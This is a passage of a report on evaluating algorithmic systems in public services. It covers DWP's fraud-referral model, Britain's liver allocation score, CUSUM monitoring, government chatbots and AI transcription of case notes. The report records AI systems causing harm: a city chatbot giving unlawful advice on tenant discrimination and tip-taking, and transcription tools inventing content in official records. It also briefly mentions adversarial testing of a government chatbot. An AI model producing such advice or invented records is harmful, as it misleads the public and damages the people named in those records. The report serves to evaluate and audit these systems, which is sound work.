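| Aged 16–24 v 35–44 | 1.67 times | 1.21 times |
| Aged 55–65 v 35–44 | 2.80 times | 0.58 times |
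| Non-UK v UK nationals | 2.27 times | 0.97 times |
| Reported an illness v did not | 0.37 times | 0.55 times |

The model performed badly for people aged 55 to 65, whom it referred much more often although staff refused their requests less often. Non-UK nationals were more than twice as likely as UK nationals to face a needless review. Refusal rates alone don't show this disparity, because staff refused about the same share of both groups' referrals. The model referred non-UK nationals more often, so the same refusal rate meant more mistakes, as with the rejected grant applications in the British government's guidance.

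Whether this is unfair depends partly on how common fraud is in each group, which the referred cases cannot show. DWP sends staff a random sample of requests that the model rated low risk, but its assessment does not break down the results by nationality.

DWP also uses random cases to claim that the model is 2.9 times as effective at finding fraud as a random sample. According to its statistical annex, this sample combines high-risk and low-risk requests "in equal proportions". If that means half of each, with fraud rates *h* and *l*, the claim cannot be right as it stands:

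$$\frac{h}{(h+l)/2} = \frac{2h}{h+l} \le 2$$

The ratio cannot exceed 2, apart from sampling error, even if no low-risk request is fraudulent. DWP may have weighted the sample to represent all requests, or may have meant that it drew the same fraction of high-risk and low-risk requests. Either would make 2.9 possible, but DWP should explain this in the annex and give the fraud rates. If 5% of all requests were fraudulent, a ratio of 2.9 would mean that 14.5% of flagged requests were fraudulent, and about six in seven flagged people would be honest.

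Sir Peter Schofield, DWP's most senior civil servant, told Parliament that the model had directly saved less than £5 million in three years, through about 7,000 refusals (Schofield, 2025, *DWP Public Accounts Committee Hearing*). He also said that DWP had no formal random programme to measure fraud in advances, so it inferred the amount from wider statistics. Its estimate for 2024–25 was between nothing and £60 million, which is too wide to show how much fraud the model misses.

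DWP's published assessment found "minimal concerns" of discrimination, on the grounds that a human always decides and that the median delay for an honest person was one day. DWP also promised to retrain the model to reduce the disparities. A one-day delay is a much lighter burden than a home visit, but it matters to someone who has asked for an advance to buy food, and some people may have waited much longer than the median.

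In August 2026 the IMA, the watchdog for European citizens' rights in Britain, closed its inquiry. *DWP's fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit* (2026) says that the IMA was satisfied, based on classified information, that nationality is not a risk factor in the model. That does not answer the concern, because DWP's own table shows that the model referred non-UK nationals more than twice as often as UK nationals.

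In October 2026 an opposition MP asked DWP how many claims AI models had referred for investigation and what the rates were by protected characteristic. DWP replied, in UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026), that it does not use AI to refer claims "directly for fraud investigation", and it gave no rates. The following month, IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026) reported that the department was testing another model to choose existing claims for review.

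### Traits that agencies do not record

Age was the only characteristic protected by British equality law that DWP's second analysis covered. Claimants can decline to answer questions about their ethnicity or disability, and DWP does not analyse a characteristic unless at least 70% of the relevant group have answered. Too few of the people the model flagged had done so. The rule helps avoid misleading results, since those who answer may differ from those who do not, but the model's treatment of a group can also go unexamined because its members distrust the department.

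The American method would help only with some of these traits, because names and neighbourhoods can indicate race but reveal very little about disability. Even for race, the brackets can fail in subgroups. Elzayn and colleagues could not be sure that their upper estimate was a true upper limit for married couples filing jointly or for people who did not claim the credit. Their method also counted anyone who was Hispanic or of mixed race as not Black. Where a country holds the data, matching records through a statistics office, as the Dutch did, is better because it avoids guesswork.

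### The burden of random checks

Random audits investigate people without any reason to suspect them. In the opening example, 950 of 1,000 claimants picked at random have made no mistake, compared with 800 of 1,000 picked by the model, so random selection adds only 150 needless investigations for every 1,000 of the model's picks it replaces. The objection to random checks is much stronger when each one is intrusive. The IRS's random audits, for example, go through a return almost line by line. The agency does about 14,000 of them a year, roughly 2% of all its audits.

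Agencies can make random audits less burdensome by paying the benefit while they check, looking first at records they already hold, and telling people that they were selected at random. They can also draw fewer cases from the groups least likely to contain errors and give each of those cases more weight when calculating overall estimates.

### Investigators who know why a case was picked

People search harder when they expect to find something. Suppose a model is useless, so that 10% of its picks and 10% of random picks contain an error. If investigators find nine in ten of the errors in the model's picks, because they think those cases are suspicious, but only six in ten of the errors in the random picks, they will record error rates of 9% and 6%, and the model will seem 50% better than chance.

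This could have happened in Sweden, where a high score led to an investigation on suspicion of intent. In the United States the bias may be in the opposite direction, because the random audits are more thorough than the ordinary ones. DWP has the best safeguard of the four agencies. Its staff receive flagged and random requests mixed together, with no risk rating or sign of which ones the model flagged. The safeguard is weaker if nearly all the requests are flagged, because staff can then treat every request as suspicious and usually be right that the model flagged it. DWP does not publish the share of requests that are flagged.

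## Monitoring Britain's liver allocation score

Since March 2018 a formula called the Transplant Benefit Score has determined which patient gets the first offer of most adult livers donated in Britain after brain death. The national transplant authority, NHS Blood and Transplant, introduced it everywhere on the same day. Evaluators have had to rely on monitoring because no hospital kept the old method to compare against. Random audits like the ones the tax agencies use would not help, because nobody can check how long a patient who received a liver would have lived without it.

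The score is a statistical formula, not machine learning. Statisticians built it by fitting survival regressions, a standard way to predict how long people live, to past patients' records. In *Does the UK's liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?*, Narayanan, Wang and colleagues still call it AI because its weights come from data and neither doctors nor patients can work it out in their heads.

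### How the score ranks patients

According to NHS Blood and Transplant's *Deceased Donor Liver Distribution and Allocation* (2025), super-urgent patients and a few other small groups are offered livers first. For most of the remaining livers, a computer chooses at random between two lists, with a 90% chance of choosing the main list, which is for people with chronic liver disease or primary liver cancer. The other list is for people with less common conditions, who are ranked by waiting time.

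On the main list, the computer considers patients who have a suitable blood group and weigh within 20 kg of the donor. It uses 16 facts about the patient and 6 about the donor to estimate how long each patient would live with this liver and how long without a transplant. The patient with the largest difference gets the offer, and the hospital has 45 minutes to accept.

Both estimates count only the next five years. If *S*₁(*t*) is the probability of being alive after *t* years with the liver and *S*₀(*t*) the probability without it, then

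$$\text{score} = \int_0^5 S_1(t)\,dt \;-\; \int_0^5 S_0(t)\,dt$$

Each integral is the average number of years a patient would live out of the next five. In this invented example, the five-year limit reverses the order of two patients:

| Expected years of life | Aged 62 | Aged 32 |
|---|---|---|
| Next five years, with the liver | 4.4 | 4.4 |
| Next five years, without it | 0.7 | 2.4 |
| **Score** | **3.7** | **2.0** |
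| Whole life, with the liver | 13 | 30 |
| Whole life, without it | 0.8 | 3.5 |
| **Lifetime gain** | **12.2** | **26.5** |

The older patient gets the liver, although the younger one would gain more than twice as many years. About 85% of recipients survive five years, so nearly everyone's predicted survival with a transplant over that period is close to 4.4 years. Narayanan and colleagues point out that the score therefore mostly measures how soon a patient would die without a transplant.

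That is defensible to measure, because the 62-year-old will probably die before many more livers become available, while the 32-year-old can wait for another. Giving the older patient the first liver may therefore save both. This works less well if new patients keep being placed ahead of the younger one, who grows sicker while waiting.

The designers chose five years because they had data for that long. A patient group warned them in 2015 that the limit would understate the benefit to younger people. However, a longer limit might help the young less than expected. *Impact of Diverse Clinical Characteristics on Survival Benefit of Liver Transplantation* estimates a gain of 6.4 years for patients aged 30 to 49, 6.3 for those aged 50 to 69 and only 4.9 for those aged 18 to 29. These estimates also stop at a fixed horizon, so they leave out more of the youngest patients' remaining years than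 anyone else's.

### Patients whom cancer seemed to help

The first serious fault to emerge was that, for three years, patients with liver cancer rarely received livers through the score. In *Implausible algorithm output in UK liver transplantation allocation scheme*, Attia, Rowe and colleagues (2023) calculated from the authority's reports that these patients were 1.58 times as likely as others to leave the list because they had died or deteriorated (95% confidence interval 1.22 to 2.06).

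That ratio alone does not prove a fault, since a tumour can grow too large for a transplant under any system. The researchers found stronger evidence by taking simulated patients without cancer, adding a tumour and changing nothing else. The patients' chance of an offer fell because the formula predicted that cancer would help them survive without a transplant. By the researchers' measure, a small tumour improved this predicted outlook about twofold.

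The formula used separate regressions for patients with and without cancer. Cancer patients on the waiting list may have had healthier livers, since many needed a transplant because of the tumour and not because the liver was failing. A regression fitted to them would then predict long survival. The problem appeared only when someone ran the same patient through both regressions, so nobody could see it by reading either set of weights. This test needs no real patients and no follow-up, so the authority could have run it before the launch.

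The authority re-estimated the formula in October 2022, four and a half years after the launch and five months before the letter appeared in *The Lancet*. In April 2025, seven patient groups were still asking in PSC Support's *NLOS Review* (2025) whether the change had worked.

### Longer waits for younger patients

The public learned of the age problem through the press. In August 2023 the BBC's *Young people wait four times longer for liver transplants* reported that younger patients waited 156 days longer on average than patients over 60. According to Personnel Today, the gap was about 40 days before the new formula. The British Liver Trust (2023) pointed out that the number of adults waiting had grown by 50% since 2019/20, but a 50% increase in everyone's wait would have widened the gap only to about 60 days.

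That November the Financial Times reported on Sarah Meredith, a 31-year-old with cystic fibrosis who had learned of the score by accident. Narayanan and colleagues write that her doctors knew little about the score and could not override it, and that there was no appeals process. She learned how it treated age from an online calculator built by Ewen Harrison, a surgeon and co-author of the cancer letter. Palak Trivedi, a liver specialist in Birmingham, told the newspaper that patients under 45 could not score high enough for priority however ill they were.

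A 2024 study by Attia's group, which the patient groups cite, puts numbers on this. It combined the records of 1,808 patients from the Edinburgh transplant unit with synthetic data and calculated their scores:

| Median, in days | Aged 25–49 | Aged 60 or over |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted survival with a transplant | 1,573 | 1,599 |
| Predicted survival without one | 861 | 263 |
| Score | 706 | 1,317 |

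The two groups were equally ill by the usual blood-test indices. Their predicted survival with a transplant differed by only 26 days, so almost all of the gap comes from the prediction that older patients would die much sooner without one. Trivedi's claim was slightly too strong, since some younger patients could reach a winning score. But many of them had to be ill enough to count as highly urgent, while some older patients could reach that score before they were ill enough to join the list.

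Older people probably die sooner than younger people with the same blood results, but the researchers warn that biases in the waiting-list data may have distorted the predictions. If the true figure for older patients were 500 days instead of 263, their advantage would shrink by more than a third.

The seven patient groups also described harm that death counts do not measure. Several people who had waited years for a transplant said they had been too ill to work or sleep, and one had made plans to end their life. The groups asked the authority to include quality of life in the score, review the weight given to age and explain the calculation publicly.

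### Fewer deaths on the waiting list

The authority's main defence is that the scheme saves lives. In *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom*, Allen, Taylor and colleagues compared the scheme's first two years with the period before it. Deaths on the waiting list fell by more than chance could plausibly explain. Survival from the day of joining the list improved, and survival after a transplant did not get worse. Attia's group also found that short-term deaths on the list fell, and that death rates became equal across age groups. The longer waits have therefore harmed younger patients' health and working lives, and perhaps shortened their lives, but have not left them more likely than older patients to die on the list.

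The later record is more mixed. NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review*, from October 2025, reports that 10% to 11% of patients died or became too ill for a transplant within a year of joining the list before the launch, and that the share has ranged from 6% to 12% since. With over 900 adults joining in most years, chance could explain the difference between 11% and 12%, but not a fall to 6%. In the scheme's best year, about 40 fewer patients died or became too ill than would have at the earlier rate, while its worst year showed no reduction.

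Fewer livers were available after the launch, which complicates the comparison. Partly because of the pandemic, liver transplants from deceased donors in British hospitals fell from 1,017 in the year before the launch to an average of about 880 a year afterwards. Keeping losses near their old level with fewer livers could be an achievement.

The score may have contributed little even to the early improvement. The authority began sharing these livers nationally the day it introduced the score, and Narayanan and colleagues suspect that national sharing helped by sending more livers to regions with many very ill patients. A simpler score combined with national sharing might have saved as many lives. Before the launch, Allen and colleagues simulated several ways of ranking patients and found this one best, but their simulation assumed that the survival predictions were correct, so it could not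 reveal errors in them.

A staged rollout could have separated the effects of national sharing from those of the new score. The authority could have begun by sharing livers nationally under the old measure of need, then switched the blood groups to the new score one at a time in random order. The comparison would have been rough because there are only four blood groups.

### The 2025 review

A formal review of the scheme began in 2025. According to *NLOS*, a September 2025 response by the charity PSC Support, the review's draft recommended that the authority stop using age as an unadjusted variable and adopt a score centred on need that includes quality of life. The draft also recommended an appeals process and a calculator for patients to work out their own scores. PSC Support, which is for people with a liver disease that usually appears in their twenties or thirties, welcomed these changes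 but complained that the authority had not made adjustments agreed more than five years earlier.

Manas (2025) announced in the December *Medical Director Bulletin* that the review was complete. He thanked Doug Thorburn, who co-wrote the authority's defence, for his work on the review, and said that Ian Rowe, who co-wrote the cancer letter, would help lead its implementation. The allocation policy in force from October 2025 still listed age among the inputs.

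The reviews and the score cover only people who have reached the waiting list. The Health Research Authority's *Equity of access to liver transplantation in the UK (EquiLT-UK) v1* describes a planned study that will link hospital records to the list to see whether income, ethnicity, age or sex affects who gets onto it.

### A running total of harms

Periodic reviews can take years to reveal a problem. A cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, updates after every case. Suppose 2% of cases normally end in harm and an agency wants to know quickly if the rate doubles to 4%. Each case changes the total by the logarithm of how much likelier its result would be at the higher rate:

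$$\text{harm: } \ln\frac{0.04}{0.02} = +0.693 \qquad\qquad \text{no harm: } \ln\frac{0.96}{0.98} = -0.021$$

The total starts at zero and can't go below it, so a long run of harmless cases can't hide a later problem. An alarm sounds if the total reaches 4.5. After 50 harmless cases the total is still zero. A harm raises it to 0.69, another 20 harmless cases lower it to 0.28, and a second harm raises it to 0.97. Starting from zero, seven harms in a row would set off the alarm.

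If the rate really has doubled, the total rises on average by 0.04 × 0.693 − 0.96 × 0.0206 = 0.0079 per case, so it would take roughly 4.5 / 0.0079 = 570 cases to trigger an alarm. This calculation ignores the floor, which limits how far early cases without harm can lower the total and so shortens the average to about 470 cases. By then about 19 people have been harmed, compared with the 9 or 10 expected at the normal rate.

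The total will also reach 4.5 occasionally when nothing is wrong. A higher threshold makes false alarms rarer but delays true ones:

| Alarm threshold | Average cases to detect a doubling | Average cases between false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 3.0 | 290 | 3,300 |
| 4.5 | 470 | 17,000 |
| 6.8 | 760 | 177,000 |

The right threshold depends on the volume of cases. Britain performs about 480 planned adult transplants a year with livers from brain-dead donors. If 2% of these patients normally died within 90 days, a national chart with a threshold of 4.5 would take about a year to detect a doubling of that rate and would give a false alarm every 35 years. Separate charts for the seven adult transplant centres would each take about seven years to detect a doubling. At the same threshold, a benefits agency that decided a million claims a year would get a false alarm every six days, and its staff would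 soon ignore the alarms. With that many claims, the agency could use a much higher threshold and still detect problems quickly.

A chart tuned to detect a doubling is poor at detecting smaller increases. Its total drifts upwards only when the harm rate exceeds about 2.9%, so a rise from 2% to 2.5% could go unnoticed for years. The chart also combines all patients' results, so it could stay at zero while deaths rose among cancer patients and fell among the rest. A separate chart for cancer patients could reveal this, but each additional chart brings its own false alarms.

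### Drift and the moving baseline

A chart also needs a baseline that still describes normal service. The liver scheme has drifted in each of the usual ways:

- The cases changed: patients with liver cancer fell from 20% to 17% of adults joining the list for planned transplants.
- The system changed: in September 2019 an untested software change altered which patients appeared in the ranking, and it took eight days to remove. The authority re-estimated the formula in 2022 and in 2023 stopped counting whether a patient was in hospital.
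- Its use changed: for over three months in 2020, hospitals could give a liver offered to one patient to another who needed it more urgently.

Taylor (2025), a statistician at the authority, notes that it updated the baseline for its CUSUM charts that March. Updating prevents false alarms when patients or treatments change, but it can also make a harm part of the baseline. If the death rate gradually rises from 2% to 3% and the agency then adopts 3% as normal, the chart returns to zero and the extra deaths no longer raise it. To guard against this, an agency can keep a second chart with the original baseline and explain any difference between the two.

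### When a prediction changes the outcome

Suppose a hospital model correctly estimates that 100 patients each have a 40% risk of dying. Staff respond, and 10 patients die instead of 40. In an accuracy check, the model would appear to overstate the risk fourfold. If analysts then refit it to the new records, it will estimate a 10% risk for similar patients. Staff may stop treating them as urgent, and deaths will rise back to 40 in every 100.

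Narayanan and colleagues describe a real case in which a model rated pneumonia patients with asthma as low-risk. These patients did have fewer complications, but only because doctors sent them to intensive care. Researchers noticed the pattern before any hospital used the model to decide which patients didn't need intensive care.

The opposite mistake is harder to notice. Suppose 70 of every 100 patients with some disease survive if surgeons operate and 30 survive if they do not. A faulty model predicts that only 30 will survive an operation, so the hospital stops operating on them. Thirty survive, as predicted, so the model passes every accuracy check even though the policy causes 40 more deaths per 100 patients. A CUSUM chart of the gap between predicted and actual deaths would not signal a problem either, but a chart comparing deaths with the rate before the hospital adopted the model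 would signal one almost immediately.

Monitoring the liver score can reveal some errors but not others. If the formula wrongly predicts that a patient can safely wait, the patient stays on the list, and if they die there, the authority counts the death. The fault with cancer patients was of this kind. If the formula wrongly predicts that a patient will soon die without a transplant, the patient gets a liver, and nobody learns that they could have waited. Any new version of the formula fitted to records from after 2018 will also lack this information.

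Doctors' efforts to compensate for the score can also hide its effects. Hospitals still choose who receives livers from donors who died after their hearts stopped. PSC Support calls these livers a lifeline for some patients whom the score disadvantages. Without them, the gap in waiting times would probably be wider. But these livers are about twice as likely to fail, so some younger patients may be accepting a greater risk to get a transplant sooner. An evaluator would need to compare the kinds of liver each age group receives, as well as waiting times and deaths.

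The authority could learn more by drawing lots between patients with nearly equal scores. It now calculates scores to five decimal places, which is far more precise than any prediction of survival. If two patients' scores differed by less than, say, 20 days, the authority could pick one at random to get the offer, and researchers could later compare those picked with those not picked. Neither patient would give up much expected benefit. The comparison would show how much an earlier offer helps people near the top of the list, and whether the formula predicts that correctly. It would show little about younger patients whose scores never get near the top.

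## Chatbots and automated case notes in government offices

Governments now use language models to answer questions from the public and to write records of meetings and interviews. A language model may word its answer differently each time someone asks the same question, and the supplier may replace the model while an office is using it. The liver score, by contrast, always gives the same number for the same inputs, so a tester can change one input and recalculate. Evaluators of language models have to read the text to find its errors, which are often omissions.

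### New York's MyCity chatbot

New York City launched the MyCity chatbot in 2023 to help business owners with the city's rules. In 2024 the news organisations The Markup and THE CITY tested it and found that some of its advice was unlawful. VICE's *Zohran Mamdani discontinues NYC’s troubled chatbot* reports that the chatbot advised landlords on how to discriminate against tenants who pay with Section 8 vouchers, a federal rent subsidy, and told employers they could take a cut of their workers' tips.

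The reporters' questions were not a random sample of what the public asks, so their tests could not measure how often the chatbot gave such advice. But questions like theirs are a good way to find serious faults, and the city could have had housing and employment lawyers write some before the launch.

The Markup's *Malfunctioning NYC AI chatbot still active* (2024) covers the city's decision to leave the chatbot online after its errors became public. It quotes Kevin Kim, the commissioner for small business services, who knew the risk of wrong answers. He had mentioned an airline sued over its chatbot's wrong answer and said that a government could not "lose that kind of trust even one time".

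Zohran Mamdani, who became mayor of New York City in January 2026, called the city's AI chatbot "functionally unusable" while explaining the city's $12 billion budget gap, according to City & State's *Mamdani’s government has started to embrace AI. Will he?* (2026). He put the chatbot's cost at about half a million dollars, but The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026) reported that building its foundations alone had cost nearly $600,000. The city has since discontinued the chatbot, which had stayed online for almost two years after reporters exposed its errors. The mayor presented its removal mainly as a way to save money.

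### Britain's GOV.UK Chat

The Government Digital Service, which runs the British government's website, released its chatbot, GOV.UK Chat, in stages. The chatbot searches the site's published guidance and uses a language model to write an answer from the pages it finds. *The findings of our first generative AI experiment* (Government Digital Service, 2024) describes how civil servants first tried to provoke inappropriate responses, experts marked the answers, and a dozen users tried the chatbot before the team invited 1,000 more.

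In that 2023 pilot, nearly 70% of users found the answers useful. The team still held the chatbot back because its answers were not accurate enough for a government site, according to Government Digital Service's *We’re running a private beta of GOV.UK Chat* (2024). Two public pilots followed, described in Government Digital Service's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026):

| Stage | Users | Questions | Answers reviewed |
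|---|---|---|---|
| Website pilot | 10,136 | 23,838 | 1,084 |
| App pilot, 2025 | 641 | 2,670 | 1,338 |

The chatbot's accuracy rose from 76% at the earliest benchmark to 90%. An answer counts as accurate only if it meets all the standards of published guidance, and many of the answers that failed were partly correct. The chatbot also gave no answer to 12% of the questions it was supposed to handle. If the 90% refers only to the answers it gave, about 79 of every 100 such questions got an accurate answer, 9 got a faulty one and 12 got none.

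A partly correct answer can still do harm. Public Sector Network's *AI is exposing the organisation* describes a reported answer that left out a threshold and included no question about the facts needed to tell whether it applied. The 90% figure does not distinguish such an omission from a trivial one.

The GOV.UK Chat team uses experts and automated tools, including a second language model, to mark the chatbot's answers (Government Digital Service's *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026)). A model can mark thousands of answers cheaply, but it may get a rule wrong in the same way as the chatbot, so experts have to check a sample of its marks.

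During the pilots, the safeguards also blocked all 508 attempts to trick the chatbot into giving harmful answers. By the rule of three, the true success rate of similar attempts could still be as high as 0.6%, and future attackers may use better methods.

Government Digital Service released the chatbot in the GOV.UK app without publicity on 26 March 2026 and launched it officially on 14 May. By then more than 7,800 people had asked it over 15,000 questions, according to the service's *Answers in seconds, 24/7* (2026). If 9 in every 100 questions got a faulty answer, as the pilot figures suggest, about 1,350 answers would have been faulty. The service planned to start testing a website version later in 2026.

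Whether that is acceptable depends on what people would have used otherwise. The Government Digital Service says its chatbot scores higher on government questions than popular consumer assistants, which many people would probably ask instead. The ODI, a British data research institute, has released CitizenQuery-UK, an open set of such questions that outsiders can use to test the consumer assistants.

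### The same notes with the gender swapped

An accurate summary can still be biased. In *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care*, Rickman (2025) took the care notes of 617 older people from a London council and made a second version of each that changed only the person's gender. Four language models then summarised both versions at six lengths, producing 29,616 summaries. Because the two versions described the same needs, any consistent difference between their summaries came from the model.

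Llama 3, from Meta, showed no significant differences. Gemma, from Google, did:

| Words in Gemma's summaries | Female version | Male version |
|---|---|---|
| Terms for physical health | 14,391 | 15,065 |
| Terms for mental health | 3,351 | 3,623 |
| "Unable" | 276 | 373 |
| "Complex" | 105 | 167 |
| "Disabled" | 1 | 18 |

In one pair of summaries, the man had "delirium, a chest infection, and Covid 19" and the woman had "subsequent health complications". Both descriptions are true, so someone checking either summary for false statements would pass it. The bias appears only when the two summaries are compared. Rickman also searched all the summaries for diagnoses that did not appear in the original notes and found only 18, so Gemma would have scored very well on a test that counted invented facts.

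The evidence is stronger for a difference in wording than for harm. Some of the word counts overstate the certainty because they treat six summaries of the same note as independent evidence. But a separate analysis of tone, which accounted for the repeated summaries, also found a difference in Gemma's summaries. Nobody tested whether social workers would offer women less care after reading them. A council could test this by giving assessors one version of each summary at random and asking how many hours of care the person needs.

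Both models date from 2024 and were small even then, so the results are weak evidence about current products. A good result on one task also doesn't guarantee a good result on another. Rickman cites a study in which Llama 3 showed more gender bias when it summarised Wikipedia content. In a similar test, *Generative pre-trained transformer reinforces historical gender bias in diagnosing women’s cardiovascular symptoms* swapped the gender in 50 heart patients' notes and found that the accuracy of GPT-4o's diagnoses differed significantly between the two versions. The researchers used 10,000 prompts, or about 200 per note, which helps separate the effect of gender from the model's ordinary variation.

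Swapping a trait in case notes works only if the other facts can stay the same. Rickman had to leave out notes that mentioned domestic violence or a mastectomy. Disability would be even harder to swap, since it often determines what care a person needs.

### Invented and missing content in official records

Transcription tools turn a recorded conversation into text, and a language model then drafts the official note. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, reports that 85 local authorities in Britain use these tools in social care (CARE, 2026). The institute interviewed 39 social workers from 17 authorities, and almost all said the tools brought real benefits (Government Technology's *AI transcription in social work saving time*).

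The study also found that one summary wrongly recorded that a person had expressed suicidal thoughts. Interviews can reveal such an error but not how often it occurs. The authorities' own evaluations could have measured this, but they concentrated on efficiency and paid less attention to the people receiving care. According to Local Government Lawyer's *AI transcription tools in social work introducing new risks to people*, the institute called current approaches to evaluation and ethics "limited and light-touch".

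Some errors in automated case notes may be impossible to prove. Hilborne (2026), in *Family justice “at risk from AI transcription tools”*, reports a warning from the legal charity JUSTICE that some tools fill gaps in poor audio with plausible text, and that some delete the recording within 30 days. A parent who disputes a sentence in court months later then has no recording to check it against, and someone who did say it can deny it. Deletion also limits evaluation, because an auditor who arrives afterwards cannot compare the note with the conversation.

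Probation officers in England and Wales use Justice Transcribe on a much larger scale. It had summarised over 1.5 million meetings by 14 September 2026, according to the Ministry of Justice's *AI Action Plan Explorer*. The ministry's *Justice Transcribe Data* (2026) estimates that the tool saved 200,000 hours over the first 1.2 million meetings, a figure reached by multiplying the number of meetings by an assumed 10 minutes. The ministry states that this does not account for the quality of the summaries. Its forecast of 450,000 hours saved a year, in *Justice Transcribe report 2 June 2026* (2026), also comes from a model. An earlier pilot reported 75% less time spent on notes and a staff rating of 4.5 out of 5.

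None of these figures measures errors. If one summary in 1,000 included a made-up threat or omitted a real one, about 1,500 people would have errors in their records that could affect how closely an officer supervises them.

The Home Office counted errors when it piloted a tool that uses GPT-4o to summarise asylum interviews. It found that 9% of the summaries were inaccurate or incomplete, and staff removed them. This protected the applicants, but it meant the pilot could not show whether caseworkers would notice a bad summary. All asylum caseworkers have had the tool since April 2026. Open Rights Group's *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*, which draws on ministers' answers and freedom of information requests, reports that checks in live use have found a higher error rate than the pilot did. The group, which campaigns for the Home Office to suspend the tool, also objects that experts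 checked only 0.3% of the summaries produced from April to July. Whether that is too few depends on how many summaries the tool produced. If it produced 100,000, experts checked 300, which is enough for a useful estimate if staff chose them at random. If it produced 10,000, they checked only 30.

Ireland's Courts Service tested its transcription system on recordings from across the country before a small live pilot. TheStory.ie's *Courts Service tested €170,000 AI transcription system* (2026) reports that staff checked more than 30,000 words by hand and found 585 errors. The service gives an error rate of 2.2%, although 585 errors in 30,000 words is slightly under 2%. Both figures count every error equally, so dropping "not" from "I did not hit him" counts the same as misspelling a street name. The danger is smaller here because judges and staff are meant to use the transcript to find a passage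 and then listen to the recording.

### Why satisfaction and time saved miss these harms

GOV.UK Chat became much more accurate, but the share of users who said they were satisfied barely changed, from just under 65% in 2023 to 64% in the app pilot. The 64% probably comes from only 45 survey responses, which would give a 95% confidence interval of about 50% to 78%, so satisfaction may have changed without the survey detecting it.

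The main problem with surveying users is that people ask a chatbot because they don't know the answer, so they may not notice when it is wrong. A bigger survey would not solve this. Government Digital Service's *How we’re designing GOV.UK Chat* (2024) reports that some users thought the chatbot's answers could not be wrong because they came from GOV.UK, and others were sure they would spot any mistake. A survey may also miss the person harmed. For example, a New York landlord might have been satisfied with advice that led to a tenant losing their home.

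The time a tool saves can increase as the service becomes more dangerous. Suppose a probation officer takes 15 minutes to write up a meeting by hand. With the tool, she takes 5 minutes if she skims the draft and 12 if she checks it against the recording. The office would record a saving of 10 minutes when she skims and 3 when she checks, so the recorded saving would be largest if nobody checked the drafts.

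### A monitoring routine

An office can measure these harms directly by checking a few hundred outputs a month. In a hypothetical example, a service produces 50,000 summaries a month, 2,000 of them about high-risk cases such as child protection or suicide.

The office keeps the recording, the draft, the final note and the model version as evidence at least until the deadline for challenging a decision has passed. It strictly limits who can listen to the recording.

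**2. Draw two random samples.** A single sample of 600 would include only about 24 high-risk cases, so the office takes 300 from each group:

| | Summaries a month | Checked | Serious errors found | Estimated errors a month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk cases | 2,000 | 300 | 24 (8%) | 160 |
| Other cases | 48,000 | 300 | 6 (2%) | 960 |

The overall error rate is 1,120 ÷ 50,000, or 2.2%. Adding the samples together would give 30 ÷ 600, or 5%, because high-risk cases make up half the checks but only 4% of the work. The office should identify high-risk cases from the case file, because searching the summaries for words such as "suicide" would miss every summary that wrongly left the subject out.

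**3. Blind marking.** Markers compare each note with the recording, which the reviewers in the Penda trial did not have. Staff should have written some of the notes without AI, and markers should not know which ones. These notes provide a comparison, since people also mishear and forget things. Markers record inventions and omissions separately and grade how serious each one is. Two people should mark some of the same notes to show how far they agree.

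For each serious error, someone checks whether staff corrected the draft before signing it and, if not, who relied on it and for which decision. The office then corrects the affected records, reconsiders any decisions based on them, tells the people concerned and searches for the same fault in other cases. If staff corrected 70% of the 1,120 monthly errors, 336 would still enter the records each month.

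**5. Offices should re-run a fixed test set whenever the model or its instructions change.** Suppose the old model answers 900 of 1,000 test questions correctly and the new one 910. If the new model fixed 60 answers and broke 50, the 95% confidence interval for the change runs from −1.1 to 3.1 percentage points, so the new model may be no better. Staff should read the 50 broken answers, because 30 of them might concern the same benefit. The set should include swapped pairs like Rickman's and every serious error found so far. Experts have to update the answers when the law changes.

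Running a small part of the set every day would catch unannounced changes. The American government launched a chatbot on America.gov on 29 September 2026, and it contradicted some of President Trump's false claims, including about the 2020 election. Within two days it had stopped answering some questions about those claims, according to The Straits Times' *US government’s new AI chatbot pulls back from debunking Trump* (2026). The results of a single outside test, such as the 37 health questions Gounder describes in *I tested America.gov, the government's AI chatbot, on health questions*, can therefore go out of date quickly.

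**6. Deciding in advance when to withdraw the system.** If the office tolerates serious errors in 2% of ordinary cases, it could suspend the tool when markers find 12 or more such errors in the monthly sample of 300. Chance would cause a needless suspension in about one month in 50. If the true rate rose to 5%, the rule would suspend the tool in about four months out of five. A cumulative sum chart could catch slower rises. Some errors should prompt action without waiting for a count. For example, one confirmed answer that tells employers to take workers' tips is enough reason to block the topic that day. Somebody outside the project needs the power to do this, and staff need to be able to work without the tool.

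Marking 600 notes at 20 minutes each would take 200 hours a month. If the tool really saved 10 minutes on each of the 50,000 summaries, marking would use about 2.4% of the time saved.

### Agents that take actions

There is very little evidence about agents, systems that carry out tasks as well as write text. In March 2026 the Government Digital Service was still experimenting with agents that could carry out tasks for GOV.UK users.

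The Ministry of Justice lists one live pilot under its plans for agents. At the Office of the Public Guardian, which investigates the misuse of powers of attorney, AI categorises the transactions in people's financial records, and investigators make the decisions. The pilot monitors accuracy, time saved, consistency and how usable the results are. The ministry's summary includes no findings yet. Even with high overall accuracy, a few transfers wrongly labelled as household spending could hide the abuse investigators are looking for.

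The accuracy of a chatbot's answers is a poor guide to how an agent would perform, because an agent's errors can accumulate over several steps. If an agent gets each of ten steps right 98% of the time, and nothing catches its mistakes, it will complete the task correctly only about 82% of the time (0.98¹⁰). If the agent can change an address or close a claim, its mistakes also take effect immediately.

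An agency could start with a shadow test in which the agent proposes each action without carrying it out, and an officer who has not seen the proposal handles the case as usual. Comparing the agent's proposals with the officer's actions would reveal wrong or unauthorised actions before they affected anyone. The agency could then let the agent carry out easily reversed actions in randomly chosen cases, and count the actions that staff or claimants later had to undo.

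## What governments require and when they may randomise

Britain, the United States and the European Union have rules or guidance for AI in public services, but none generally requires an agency to compare people whose cases are handled with an AI system to people whose cases are handled without one. The American and European rules focus on testing and monitoring the system itself. Britain has the most detailed advice on measuring effects, but little of it is binding.

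| | Testing the system | Measuring its effect on people | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | Left to other guidance | Evaluation expected, with randomised trials considered first | Departments, the Treasury and a central evaluation team |
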